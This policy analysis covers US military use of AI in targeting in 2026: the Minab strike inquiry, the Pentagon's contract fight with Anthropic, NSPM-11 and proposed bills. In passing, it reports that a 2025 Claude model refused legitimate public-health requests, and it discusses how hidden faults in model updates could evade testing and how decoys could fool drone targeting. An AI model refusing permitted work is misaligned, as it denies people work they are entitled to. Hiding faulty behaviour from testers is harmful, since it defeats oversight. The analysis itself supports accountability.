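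The third kind needs more care, because "the commander ignored a warning" could describe several situations. An officer might have opened the alert for the school, looked at the old image and accepted the risk, which would be a poor judgment. A staff member might have dismissed hundreds of alerts with one click, so that no one considered the school separately, which would be the result of a bad procedure. Or the alert might have stayed in the database without reaching the screen of the officer who approved the target, in which case the designers of the system would share the fault. If the record showed only the approval, investigators could not tell from it which of these had happened.

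If CNN's sources are right, the people concerned overrode a correct warning from the system, which is not the usual form of automation bias. In that case, more alerts would have helped only if someone had been required to resolve each one. According to The Decoder, some targeting experts propose automatically comparing target lists with public services such as Google Maps. This would be sensible and inexpensive, and it might well have flagged the school, but it would still have needed a person with the time and authority to act on the flag.

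Commanders may have had an understandable reason to proceed with old information. It is often still correct, since a pier or a runway does not move, and analysts may not be able to get a fresh image of every site before a surprise attack. Barring every target with an old entry might have left Iran able to hit American bases with missiles. The senators replied in effect that haste was a poor excuse, because the administration had spent weeks planning the war. Checking 1,000 targets again at half an hour each would take 500 hours, or ten hours for a team of 50. Staff could also have started with buildings close to homes and streets, where a change of use is more likely and more dangerous.

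Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) concluded in March that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions, which the law of war requires. That was a quick conclusion, since old data alone do not establish what the staff could have done about them. Later reports of the 2019 remark and the alerts strengthen it considerably, because they suggest that the military's own systems already contained the means of discovering the error. The dismissal record, if one exists, would be among the most important evidence.

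### What the department has not released

An American general from outside Central Command, whom the Pentagon has not named, led the investigation and submitted a first version of the report in April. The senators asked for the complete report and an unclassified version by 20 July. On 24 July, Kaine asked who still had to approve the report and set a deadline of 14 August for answers. The department does not appear to have published the findings since.

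Investigators could have had more evidence by then. After a strike, analysts normally assess the damage in three stages. The first two establish whether the weapon hit and damaged the intended target, and staff finished both within a week. In the third, analysts, typically from the DIA, review all the relevant satellite images and other intelligence. As of early July nobody had ordered this third stage, three sources told Cohen (*US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*). The sources called the delay unprecedented for a noteworthy strike.

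A US official told Cohen that the independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage, because the case needed a body unconnected to the agencies involved in the strike. This argument has some force, since the DIA had supplied the outdated data and would have been reviewing its own work. But one of the sources pointed out that both could have gone ahead at the same time, with the DIA's review serving as evidence for the investigators. The official also attributed the delay since April to the need to look further into failures that went back years.

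Sources also told Cohen that Central Command had "locked down" what service members said in interviews, so that only a handful of officers could read it. Investigators often restrict testimony to protect witnesses and keep accounts independent. The drawback was unusually serious here because commanders were still launching strikes and could have used the information to avoid another mistake.

The Pentagon also had few specialists left to examine the case. The Intercept (2026) reported that staff numbers at the department's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence fell from 40 in January 2025 to nine by the end of that year. Officials told the publication that the remaining staff were not allowed to investigate major incidents such as Minab.

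In July a Defense Department official said only that the investigation was continuing. Asked whether he would release the findings, Trump said he would have to speak to the generals and added, "I don't think there can be a conclusive report." Some questions may stay open, such as what an officer was thinking when the alert appeared. Logs, if the system kept them, would make it much easier to establish whether the database contained a warning and whether anyone dismissed it.

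### The September hearing and the revised doctrine

On 16 September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions that AI supports. Oliverio (2026) reported the testimony in the Military Times article *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. The testimony is consistent with Cooper's statement that people make the final decisions, because Cooper was describing who decides and the witnesses doubted how much control the decision provides. Experiments on missed errors support their doubt.

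Cooper's assurance still has value because it means a commander remains answerable for each strike. But the reported facts of Minab are compatible with it. According to CNN, a senior officer had to approve every target on the list, so a human would have approved the school's inclusion, whether or not AI helped put it there.

The department could give Congress better evidence by having independent reviewers examine a random sample of the 13,000 targets. If they checked 300 and found three that were misidentified on the target list, the estimated error rate would be about 1 per cent. The true rate would probably lie between 0.2 and 2.9 per cent, or roughly 30 to 380 wrong targets in the whole campaign. The department would not have to publish the targets, but it would need to have kept the strike records and to give the reviewers access to them.

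Bloomberg reported in June 2026 that the department's revised targeting doctrine gives AI a more active role. Doctrine matters more for decision-support software than for weapons because Directive 3000.09 does not cover such software. A more active role could mean that software drafts a target list and an analyst checks each entry before it moves forward. It could also mean that software keeps the list up to date and passes targets on unless somebody objects. A commander would approve the strike in both cases, but in the second, an old entry could reach the commander without an analyst rechecking it.

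## The "any lawful use" order and the contract dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic's terms for military work ruled out lethal autonomous warfare. Military staff reportedly used its Claude models during the Iran campaign. Seven weeks before the first strikes, Secretary Hegseth had ordered the department to stop buying AI on such terms. The dispute that followed tested whether a supplier can use a contract to keep people in control of weapons.

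### The January strategy

Hegseth's order is part of an AI strategy memorandum that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January 2026. He wanted models free from any usage policy (a supplier's terms listing forbidden uses) that "may limit lawful military applications". He gave the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment 180 days, until 8 July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

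The "any lawful use" term removes any limits beyond the law that a supplier might want, but it does not make an unlawful strike lawful. Human control then depends on the law and the department's own policy. Directive 3000.09 permits autonomous weapons, so the term removes a supplier's ban on them.

The rest of the strategy is about speed. Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He told the CDAO to get the newest models to users within 30 days of public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying models. He also told the office to measure how quickly projects deploy AI, how much people use it and how it affects missions, but he did not ask it to measure how often users catch the software's mistakes.

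A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive "non-statutory requirements", and Hegseth listed testing and certification among the areas where he wanted barriers removed. On its face, this power extends to department directives, including 3000.09, although he did not name it. The board cannot waive a statute, so the department would still have to notify Congress of a waiver under the directive. Hegseth also told the CDAO to align all existing AI policy guidance with the memorandum.

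Some of this haste may improve safety, because newer models are often more reliable than the ones they replace, but the 30-day target also limits the time for testing. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, a law firm's guide for contractors, predicted that the "any lawful use" term would conflict with suppliers' usual safety policies. By then the department was already arguing with Anthropic about the term.

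### Two uses that Anthropic would not allow

Most public information about the negotiations comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which draws on emails and sworn statements from both sides. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the department used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Its terms were looser than the commercial terms and allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The department did not treat these limits as a security risk at the time. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

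That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a platform meant to give AI to about three million military and civilian staff. The department asked Anthropic to drop every limit and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the consequences of a mistake. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Better models may remove the first objection, but they would strengthen the second, which concerns the law.

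The department objected that a company should not restrict lawful military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, cited a meeting on 4 December 2025 at which, by his account, Anthropic's leaders said that officials would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. If they proposed this, it was a poor arrangement for an emergency, because a commander under attack cannot wait for a company to decide. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy.

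The limit on weapons was also narrower than the public argument made it seem. It did not stop analysts from using Claude to sort intelligence or propose targets for an officer to approve. Full compliance would not have required anyone to recheck the old database entry for the school in Minab.

### The measures against the company

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the department exclude a supplier from sensitive systems, or he might use the Defense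 Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Claude was dangerous and the second that the department needed it.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but wrote that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" provide the access the department wanted. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Department of War. About an hour later, Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. He ordered the supply chain designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defence. The strikes on Iran began the following day, and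 the phase-out covered the whole 38-day campaign.

Hegseth formally made the designation on 3 March. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." On 5 March the department's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

### Two courts and two statutes

Hegseth had relied on two procurement statutes, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court on 9 March.

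| | California | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court, Judge Rita Lin | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, three judges |
| Statute behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Interim ruling | 26 March: blocked the measures | 8 April: refused to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic on most claims | 25 September: for the department, by two votes to one |

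The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that § 3252 is meant for covert sabotage by an adversary, whereas Anthropic had openly insisted on contract terms. It found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for public criticism and had given it no chance to respond first. Michael had warned in March that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation, but by the summer the government no longer relied on that claim. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and that no statute supported the ban on contractors' unrelated dealings with Anthropic. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic to supply honest updates.

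The appeals court gave the department much more latitude. In April it weighed possible financial harm to one company against having judges manage the supply of AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September the majority found "ample support" for the department's conclusion that keeping Claude in its systems was a national-security risk under the 2018 statute, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, and Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

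Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* indicates what the majority was thinking at the May hearing. Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable", and Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Their concern is reasonable, but it applies to every supplier of large language models, so it cannot explain why the department excluded Anthropic and kept buying from its competitors. The case against the company therefore rested largely on trust.

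On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the court had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. As of early December, the request still appears to be pending. Unless the court changes the outcome, the department can exclude Claude under the 2018 statute despite Anthropic's victory in California. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported in September that the department had nearly finished moving these workloads.

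Neither court had to decide how much human control the law requires. In its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), Anthropic accepts that the department may choose its contractors and negotiate its terms. Judge Lin (2026) also left the department free to switch suppliers when she blocked the measures in March. A final victory would therefore protect Anthropic from punishment for insisting on its limits but would not oblige the department to accept them.

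### The terms that other suppliers accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement for classified work within hours of the break with Anthropic, and published parts of it the next day. The contract allows "all lawful purposes", but OpenAI said it had kept red lines against mass domestic surveillance and against using its technology to direct autonomous weapons. The table compares OpenAI's description of the agreement with the California court's description of Anthropic's earlier terms.

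| | Anthropic's terms for Claude Gov | OpenAI's agreement, as OpenAI described it |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent direction of autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control |
| Deployment | On systems that Anthropic cannot enter; it cannot alter or shut down the model | In the cloud only, with safety filters that OpenAI runs and updates |
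| Supplier's staff | Provide the model and respond to the department's requests | Engineers and safety researchers with security clearances take part |

The weapons term in OpenAI's contract applies only where another rule requires human control. Directive 3000.09 does not require anyone to approve each target, so an autonomous weapon that had passed senior review might comply. OpenAI said the contract refers to the policies in force when it was signed, which would prevent a later rewrite of the directive from loosening the term.

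Its means of enforcement look stronger than Anthropic's, if they work as described. A company that runs the filters can detect and block some forbidden requests, and keeping the model in the cloud makes it harder to use on a drone that has lost its data link. In an internal memo that leaked to the press, Amodei called the safety layer "safety theater", though he was writing about a competitor that had just won business from his company. The arrangement also fits poorly with the department's complaint about Anthropic, because a supplier that can update filters on a live system has more power to interrupt an operation than one that cannot reach its model.

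By June the department was also testing models from Google and xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Neither company appears to have published comparable contract terms. Under the January strategy, their contracts should contain the "any lawful use" language, but outsiders cannot tell what terms the contracts set for filters, staff or access to logs.

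### What a supplier can see on a classified network

Anthropic could not enforce its usage policy unless it knew of violations, and it had no direct way to detect them. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the policy "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic cannot read the department's prompts. Claude Gov includes software that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the software cannot block anything.

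The prompts, outputs and scores therefore remain with the department, or with the contractors and cloud companies that run its platforms. The court's account does not establish which of them keeps the logs or for how long. The record of a single decision may be spread among several organisations. The platform's operator might hold the analyst's question, the cloud company might know which version of the model answered it, and a military command would hold the strike order.

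If a unit connected Claude to a group of armed drones and let it choose their targets, Anthropic would probably learn of it only from a news report or an insider. Anthropic might have a claim for breach of contract, but it would need evidence from a classified network. Its claim might also be against a partner company, since the firms that ran the platforms had agreed to the usage policy. Meanwhile the model would keep working, because Anthropic cannot switch it off.

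The inspector general could ask for the logs, but might regard a supplier's terms as a commercial matter. If the contract allowed "any lawful use", there might be no breach to investigate. The inspector general would then ask whether the unit had obtained senior review under the directive.

Even asking about a possible breach can hurt a supplier. Michael justified the designation partly by saying that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of its technology during an active operation. The executive had raised the matter with a software vendor. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had tried to stop the operation, and Amodei had told the department that the company had no objection. The department had some reason for concern, because a supplier's doubts could unsettle a partner at a critical time. But a company that cannot see the logs has almost no way to check for a breach other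 than asking questions.

A contract could deal with this by naming a reviewer with the necessary clearances, such as a small team under the inspector general. The team could search the logs for forbidden uses and tell the supplier only whether it had found any. This would keep the department's operations secret without leaving the supplier to rely on rumours.

### When the model changes

A deployed Claude model stays the same until the department replaces it with a new one trained by Anthropic. Before approving the new model, the department and its cloud providers test it with prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with those of people and earlier models. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests. The department therefore controls when a new version enters service.

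Michael's remaining worry was that a supplier could hide a harmful change in an update. The court noted that the government had offered no evidence that its tests would miss one. But if a model misbehaves once in every 10,000 prompts, a test of 1,000 prompts has about a 10 per cent chance of revealing it. Testers would need roughly 30,000 prompts for a 95 per cent chance, and more if the fault appeared only in an unusual situation. The same limits apply whether the fault is accidental or deliberate, and whether the model is OpenAI's or Anthropic's. A department that adopts new models within 30 days of their release has less time to look for such faults and depends more on good logs to find them afterwards.

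An update can also change what a model refuses to do. A supplier could train a limit into the model, which would work on a classified network without the supplier seeing the prompts. But the model may then refuse legitimate work. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and Anthropic had to work with the government to fix the problem. A similar refusal in a military headquarters could lead to deaths. The development record should therefore show what each version refused in testing and what it got wrong.

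### Contract, policy or law

The department's best argument is about who should be accountable for the use of force. Voters can remove a president and Congress can question a secretary, but neither has much control over a company's usage policy. If a headquarters combined models from three companies, its staff might have to follow three different lists of forbidden uses, written by people with no responsibility for the mission. A supplier could also forbid a weapon that had passed every test and won senior approval. "Any lawful use" gives commanders the same rules for every model.

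The best case for Anthropic is that, as the company that trained the model, it is well placed to know how the model fails, and a manufacturer can reasonably decline to sell a product for a purpose it considers unsafe. Anthropic was open about its two limits, the department had worked under them for about two years, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help move the work to another supplier. A contract can also cover a new danger before Congress passes a law or the department revises a directive.

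Each argument is sound for a different kind of limit. A contract suits terms specific to a particular model, such as the conditions in which it has been tested, notice of changes, and who may examine its logs. It works poorly for a general rule on whether software may choose whom to kill, because the department can avoid the rule by changing supplier, as it did here. A directive or statute would still apply after a change of supplier, but the department can rewrite or waive its own directive, and a statute takes longer to pass and may define the technology badly.

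President Trump's June memorandum has since addressed the question with contract provisions, and the dispute has prompted bills in Congress that also address it.

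## The 2026 presidential order to rewrite Directive 3000.09

President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) on 5 June 2026, three months after Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. It applies to the Department of War, the intelligence agencies and other agencies with a national security role. Most of it is about getting AI to these agencies faster, but one sentence orders a new version of Directive 3000.09.

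The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September, to issue the update and requires a review of the directive every year. It does not specify which rules to change. The new text must lead to AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities", and it must fit the memorandum's general policy. Under that policy, agencies have to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but they also have to test AI rigorously and make sure it is reliable and controllable, meaning that someone can monitor and correct it. Officials could cite the first requirement to justify shortening senior review, or the second to justify keeping it.

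The directive's phrase "human judgment" does not appear in the memorandum. The memorandum mentions human oversight only to complain that America's competitors have little regard for it. Commanders and agency heads "remain responsible and accountable", but only for avoiding censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance, and for protecting Americans' civil liberties and privacy. These obligations do not cover a mistaken strike abroad, although commanders must follow the law of war in any case. In its statement *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the American privacy group EPIC describes even the promises on civil liberties as lip service.

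The contract provisions are meant to prevent a supplier from interrupting an operation. Agencies must ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it "without Federal Government knowledge and approval". If a company repeatedly acts against the memorandum's policies, agencies must end its contracts as far as the law allows, even if it is only a subcontractor. Agencies can grant exceptions for up to a year and must report each one to two of the President's advisers. The 2023 directive sets no such time limit on waivers of senior review.

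The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) reads this as an order to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products, but the wording is less definite. Anthropic had no technical means of switching Claude off, and it is debatable whether a contract term alone enables a company to "prevent use". The order could affect OpenAI more, because OpenAI says it runs filters on its models. Those filters would be allowed if the phrase about government approval covers the whole list, but perhaps not if it covers only modifications. The clause clearly helps investigators in one respect, because a company that needs approval to change a model must tell the department about the change, and the development record can then show when it happened.

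### What happened to the October 2024 framework

Trump's memorandum also rescinds President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 of October 2024 "and associated guidance". It does not name that guidance, but the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) has almost certainly lapsed, because Biden's officials wrote it to carry out a section of his memorandum.

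The framework left autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to Directive 3000.09. It mattered for targeting because it covered software that the directive leaves out. Agencies could not use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike, or to determine whether civilians were present, unless they had tested it rigorously and trained staff oversaw the estimates. They also had to take precautions with "high-impact" AI, which included any system whose output was a principal basis for a decision that could create significant risks to safety or human rights. Software that ranked buildings for attack seems to fit that description. The framework presumed that software was high-impact if it classified people as suspected terrorists to inform decisions affecting their safety.

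Agencies also had to compile an annual inventory of their high-impact uses, as DataGuidance notes. The table compares the framework with the public text of its replacement.

| | October 2024 framework | NSPM-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | Clear human accountability for AI-based decisions; procedures against automation bias | Commanders and agency heads accountable for civil liberties and privacy; AI must be controllable |
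| Prohibited uses | Nine, including untested casualty estimates and removing the human in the loop from critical nuclear actions | Censorship, ideological bias, unauthorised or unlawful surveillance |
| Inventories | Every year, for high-impact uses | None specified; a later policy must include reporting requirements |
| Monitoring | Regular tests during use, with results available to operators | Testing and verification, with standard methods due for White House review within 120 days |

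The framework was not especially strict. Many of its requirements applied only "as appropriate" or "to the extent practicable", agencies could obtain waivers, and they had until April 2025 to adopt the precautions for high-impact AI. It was also still in force, at least formally, during the strikes on Iran. But it directed agencies to guard against overreliance on software and, where practicable, to have someone outside the development team evaluate a high-impact system.

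Trump ordered a replacement policy for AI in national security systems, also within 90 days. Its drafters are supposed to keep it consistent with the rules for ordinary federal systems where appropriate, which could bring back some of the oversight duties. But because civilian agencies do not plan air strikes, the drafters would probably have to add any rule on casualty estimates separately. The memorandum also called for a classified annex by the same date. The public could not tell whether the annex contained strict rules on targeting or exceptions to them.

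### No revised directive in public

The department does not appear to have published a new version of Directive 3000.09. On 24 July, Just Security described the update as pending. In early December, three months after the deadline, the January 2023 version was still the latest one public.

The department may be late, as it was with the charter for its AI office, or it may have issued a new version without releasing it, since NSPM-11 does not require publication. Congress should know which, because the department must notify the defence committees of any change and explain the reasons. Outsiders cannot use the memorandum to force the department to act, because it creates no rights enforceable in court. The deadline did not cancel the old directive, so its rules on human judgment, testing and senior review still apply unless Hegseth has replaced it.

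Proposals for the new text differ in scope. Just Security proposes tighter definitions, including how closely a "target group" must be bounded and where AI agents belong. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* would treat the whole AI-enabled kill chain as a weapon system, including the software that combines sensor data and selects targets. This could bring programs such as Maven under the directive and close its largest gap. It would also give reviewers much more work while the White House wants faster deployment.

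Annual revision would complicate record-keeping. A drone that passed senior review in 2026 might still be in service in 2030, after four more reviews of the directive. An investigator would need to know which version of the directive the officials had applied, so the development record should include it along with the software version.

### The case for faster approval

Supporters of speed can point to weapons already in use. In February 2025, Russia deployed the V2U, a drone that Ukrainian intelligence described as autonomous. According to Just Security, it can operate where jamming blocks radio control and can reportedly use AI to select and attack targets by itself. In June 2025, Ukraine struck airfields deep inside Russia with small quadcopters. Operators chose the targets, but the drones could adjust their flight after losing the signal.

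In a memorandum of 29 June, *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (Department of War, 2026), Hegseth wrote that adversaries together produce millions of unmanned systems a year, while the United States has been slow to field them at scale. Vincent reported in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) that Hegseth later argued the lesson of Ukraine was the need for a system built to adapt, rather than the value of any one type of drone.

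Slow reviews can leave troops with outdated software. If an enemy found a new way to deceive a drone every 30 days, and each software change took 60 days to approve, every approved version would be out of date before it reached them. Rules can also become outdated. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS that a policy on this technology could be outdated within six months, and that its drafters must consider what adversaries are doing.

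An organisation can support an update without wanting weaker rules. ARI, which has asked Congress to require a minimum time for human decisions, praised the memorandum for its attention to testing and to new guidance on autonomous weapons.

It is harder to show that Directive 3000.09 delays weapons. The department seems to have published only one count of senior reviews, in 2019, and it was zero. Many complaints about delay concern weapons that shoot down drones. A spokesperson for the department's counter-drone task force said it would not accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). But a supervised gun that defends a base against a drone swarm would usually be exempt from senior review already, so abolishing the review would not get it to the base any sooner.

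Review by senior officials could delay an attack drone that picks its own targets, especially if engineers keep retraining it. The officials could approve a defined range of changes in advance and list the tests that each new version must pass. Engineers could then update the drone within days, and any change outside the range would still go back to the officials.

### Senator Gallego's questions

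A week after Trump signed the order, Senator Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth doubting that anyone could have analysed the risks properly under such a short deadline (Gallego, 2026). He asked six questions, beginning with how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, whether from a weapon or from a strike that software had recommended. The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 are a reason to take that question seriously.

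Two questions were about deliberate manipulation. Gallego asked whether adversaries might try to provoke an accident with an American autonomous weapon to get an ally to close its bases or airspace to US forces. For example, an enemy who had captured a drone and learned what its software looks for could fit dummy launch rails to fuel tankers in the allied country, so that the drone would mistake them for launchers. A test of whether the drone can find hidden launchers would not reveal this weakness. Testers would also have to show it harmless vehicles disguised as launchers, and a compressed test schedule may not leave time for that.

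Gallego also asked what protects civilians in host countries, and whether the department briefs allies about autonomous weapons in their territory. He asked whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a Pentagon organisation that works on these systems, had any staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm, at a time when the department had few such specialists left.

Gallego requested answers by 26 June. He had heard nothing when he spoke to NOTUS about a week after sending the letter, and it is unclear whether the department has replied since. An official told NOTUS that responsibility for the lawful use of AI rests "with the human operator and the chain of command". That statement covers who is responsible after a friendly-fire incident but does not answer Gallego's question about how to prevent one.

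Horowitz was less worried about the update because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. Troops have good reason to want weapons that do not hit their own side, but the military has less incentive to prevent harm it may never hear about, such as civilian deaths that nobody investigates.

### Who would answer for compliance

Hegseth's 29 June memorandum put most unmanned systems under a single portfolio manager, whom Breaking Defense (2026) compared to a "czar". The manager reports to Deputy Secretary Feinberg and oversees smaller drones, ground vehicles, most uncrewed vessels, counter-drone weapons and the software for autonomy and swarming. The largest existing programmes stay outside the portfolio. The table compares the new role with responsibilities under the 2023 directive.

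| Task | 2023 directive | Portfolio manager |
|---|---|---|
| Submitting a weapon for senior review | The armed service or agency responsible | Not mentioned |
| Safety standards | Under secretary for research and engineering oversees thresholds of risk and reliability | Sets safety certification standards for the portfolio |
| Testing | Services test; the director of operational testing sets standards for data | Oversees operational tests and determines when a system is ready for mass production |
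| Stopping a weapon | Senior reviewers can refuse approval | Can halt fielding, as far as the law allows |
| Use in combat | Commanders and operators | No authority |

The new arrangement makes it easier to identify who is responsible before a weapon enters service. In August the Navy created a similar post for its own robotic systems, blaming years of fragmented practices that "dispersed accountability" (U.S. Navy, *Department of the Navy Establishes Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager*, 2026). The department's portfolio manager must also list all existing programmes in the portfolio within 90 days of appointment. An inspector general could use that list to choose programmes to examine.

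The manager's duties conflict, because the same person must deliver the weapons quickly, set the safety standards and oversee the tests. Hegseth's memorandum calls speed of execution "paramount". Feinberg has a similar conflict, because he supervises the manager and can also waive senior review for the manager's weapons. He also chairs the board that advises the manager. Its initial members include three of the four officials who carry out senior reviews, but not the fourth, the under secretary for policy, though Feinberg can add members. The under secretary still leads on autonomy policy but must now coordinate it with the manager.

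The manager can also influence what outsiders learn. Other parts of the department must coordinate with the manager before talking to Congress about programmes in the portfolio. Once the manager has the necessary delegated authority, they will decide what information about these systems to classify.

Hegseth wants to combine responsibilities further in the Autonomous Warfare Command, which he announced on 30 September. It would have "service-like authorities", which usually means powers to buy equipment and train people. He intends to "fuse procurement with operations" so that troops and engineers can adapt weapons together, with more decisions made near the front. Each armed service would set up its own component of the command (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

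At present a service develops and tests a weapon, and a combatant commander uses it within the limits of those tests. If a drone hits the wrong vehicle, each can blame the other. A command that bought the drone and trained its operators would have fewer excuses. But it would lose a useful check, because a commander who depends on another organisation's weapon has good reason to question it closely.

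Adapting weapons near the front would also increase the number of versions in use. If 50 units each changed their drones' software every two weeks, they would produce 1,300 versions a year, too many for three senior officials to study. Compliance would depend on whether each unit recorded which version it flew, what tests that version had passed and who had approved the change.

The team preparing the command plans to discuss its powers with Congress by 31 December 2026 and to send Trump a nominee for commander by 7 January 2027. It aims for an initial capability by 1 October 2027. None of the milestones Vincent reports from the team's 30 November memorandum concerns testing or record-keeping. The command and the portfolio manager would both have a role in buying drones, so their division of work needs settling. Since the command needs legislation, Congress could specify which of them must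 submit a weapon for senior review and which must keep the weapon's records.

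## The record-keeping and human-control bills of 2026

Congress usually makes rules for the department through the National Defense Authorization Act, an annual defence policy law. The provisions on autonomous weapons now in force are mostly reporting requirements. The department must report every year on approvals and deployments, and separately on any change to Directive 3000.09 or waiver under it.

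The duty to report waivers depends on what the directive contains. If the department removed senior review from the directive, it would have to notify Congress of the change but would then have no waivers of that review to report. The reports also do not cover individual engagements, so a committee could learn that officials had approved a drone but not whether the drone kept any record of what it hit.

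The act for fiscal year 2026 dealt with AI more broadly. GovWin IQ's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?* (2026), a market analysis for contractors, counted nearly three times as many AI measures as in the previous year's act. One required the department to set up a team to assess AI models and write a common framework for doing so. These assessments should improve the development record, but they would not show an investigator what an analyst saw before a particular strike.

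### Four Senate bills

Several members of Congress, including Senator Elissa Slotkin and Representatives Beyer, Barrett and Jacobs, proposed going further in 2026. Five other Democratic senators wrote four bills that differ sharply in how much autonomy they would allow.

The *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced on 2 June, would ban most autonomous weapons unless Congress approved them one by one. Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, introduced two days later, would allow autonomous weapons but require the director of operational testing to certify those that can work without human supervision. Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (HALO Act) would make a named commander accountable for each engagement or class of engagements.

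Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed wrote the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, the bill most favourable to AI. The bill would set a department policy to "maximize uses of autonomy and artificial intelligence capabilities" as far as practicable, under rigorous human oversight.

| | Coons and Reed | Kelly | Schiff | Gillibrand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Autonomous weapons and AI capabilities | Autonomous weapons and AI capabilities | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that use AI to generate, rank or engage targets | Autonomous weapons and other "high-consequence" AI, including software that recommends targets |
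| Form of human control | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" and a way to deactivate the system | "Ultimate human responsibility", with supervision and intervention where the design suits them | A designated commander with "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control" | An accountable decision-maker able to pause or override the system |
| Records | System data after operational tests; no express duty to log engagements | Target-selection data, decision logic and operator actions | As in Kelly's bill, plus the designated commander's actions; secure logging | Logs and retention sufficient for oversight and investigation |
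| How long to keep them | No period | No period | No period | No period |
| Who inspects or receives information | Engineering and testing officials; yearly report to Congress | Testing office; classified briefings to Congress twice a year | Cleared department staff; testing office; reports to three committees in each chamber | The approving official; notices to the armed services committees |
| Incident reporting | None | Central repository, including near misses | Central repository run by the testing office | Contractors report within 72 hours or 7 days |
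| Waivers | Updated legal review | None | None | Congress can approve a named system for three years |
| Exemptions | Supervised defences and others; also unsupervised weapons that prove safer | Does not prohibit supervised interceptors | Urgent defences that pose no foreseeable danger to people; systems that only identify targets | From the ban: supervised defence of bases and crewed platforms, and some other uses |
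| Penalties | None | None for individuals; no fielding of unsupervised weapons without certification | None for individuals; the department must stop using systems that do not comply | None for individuals; no fielding of exempt weapons without certification |

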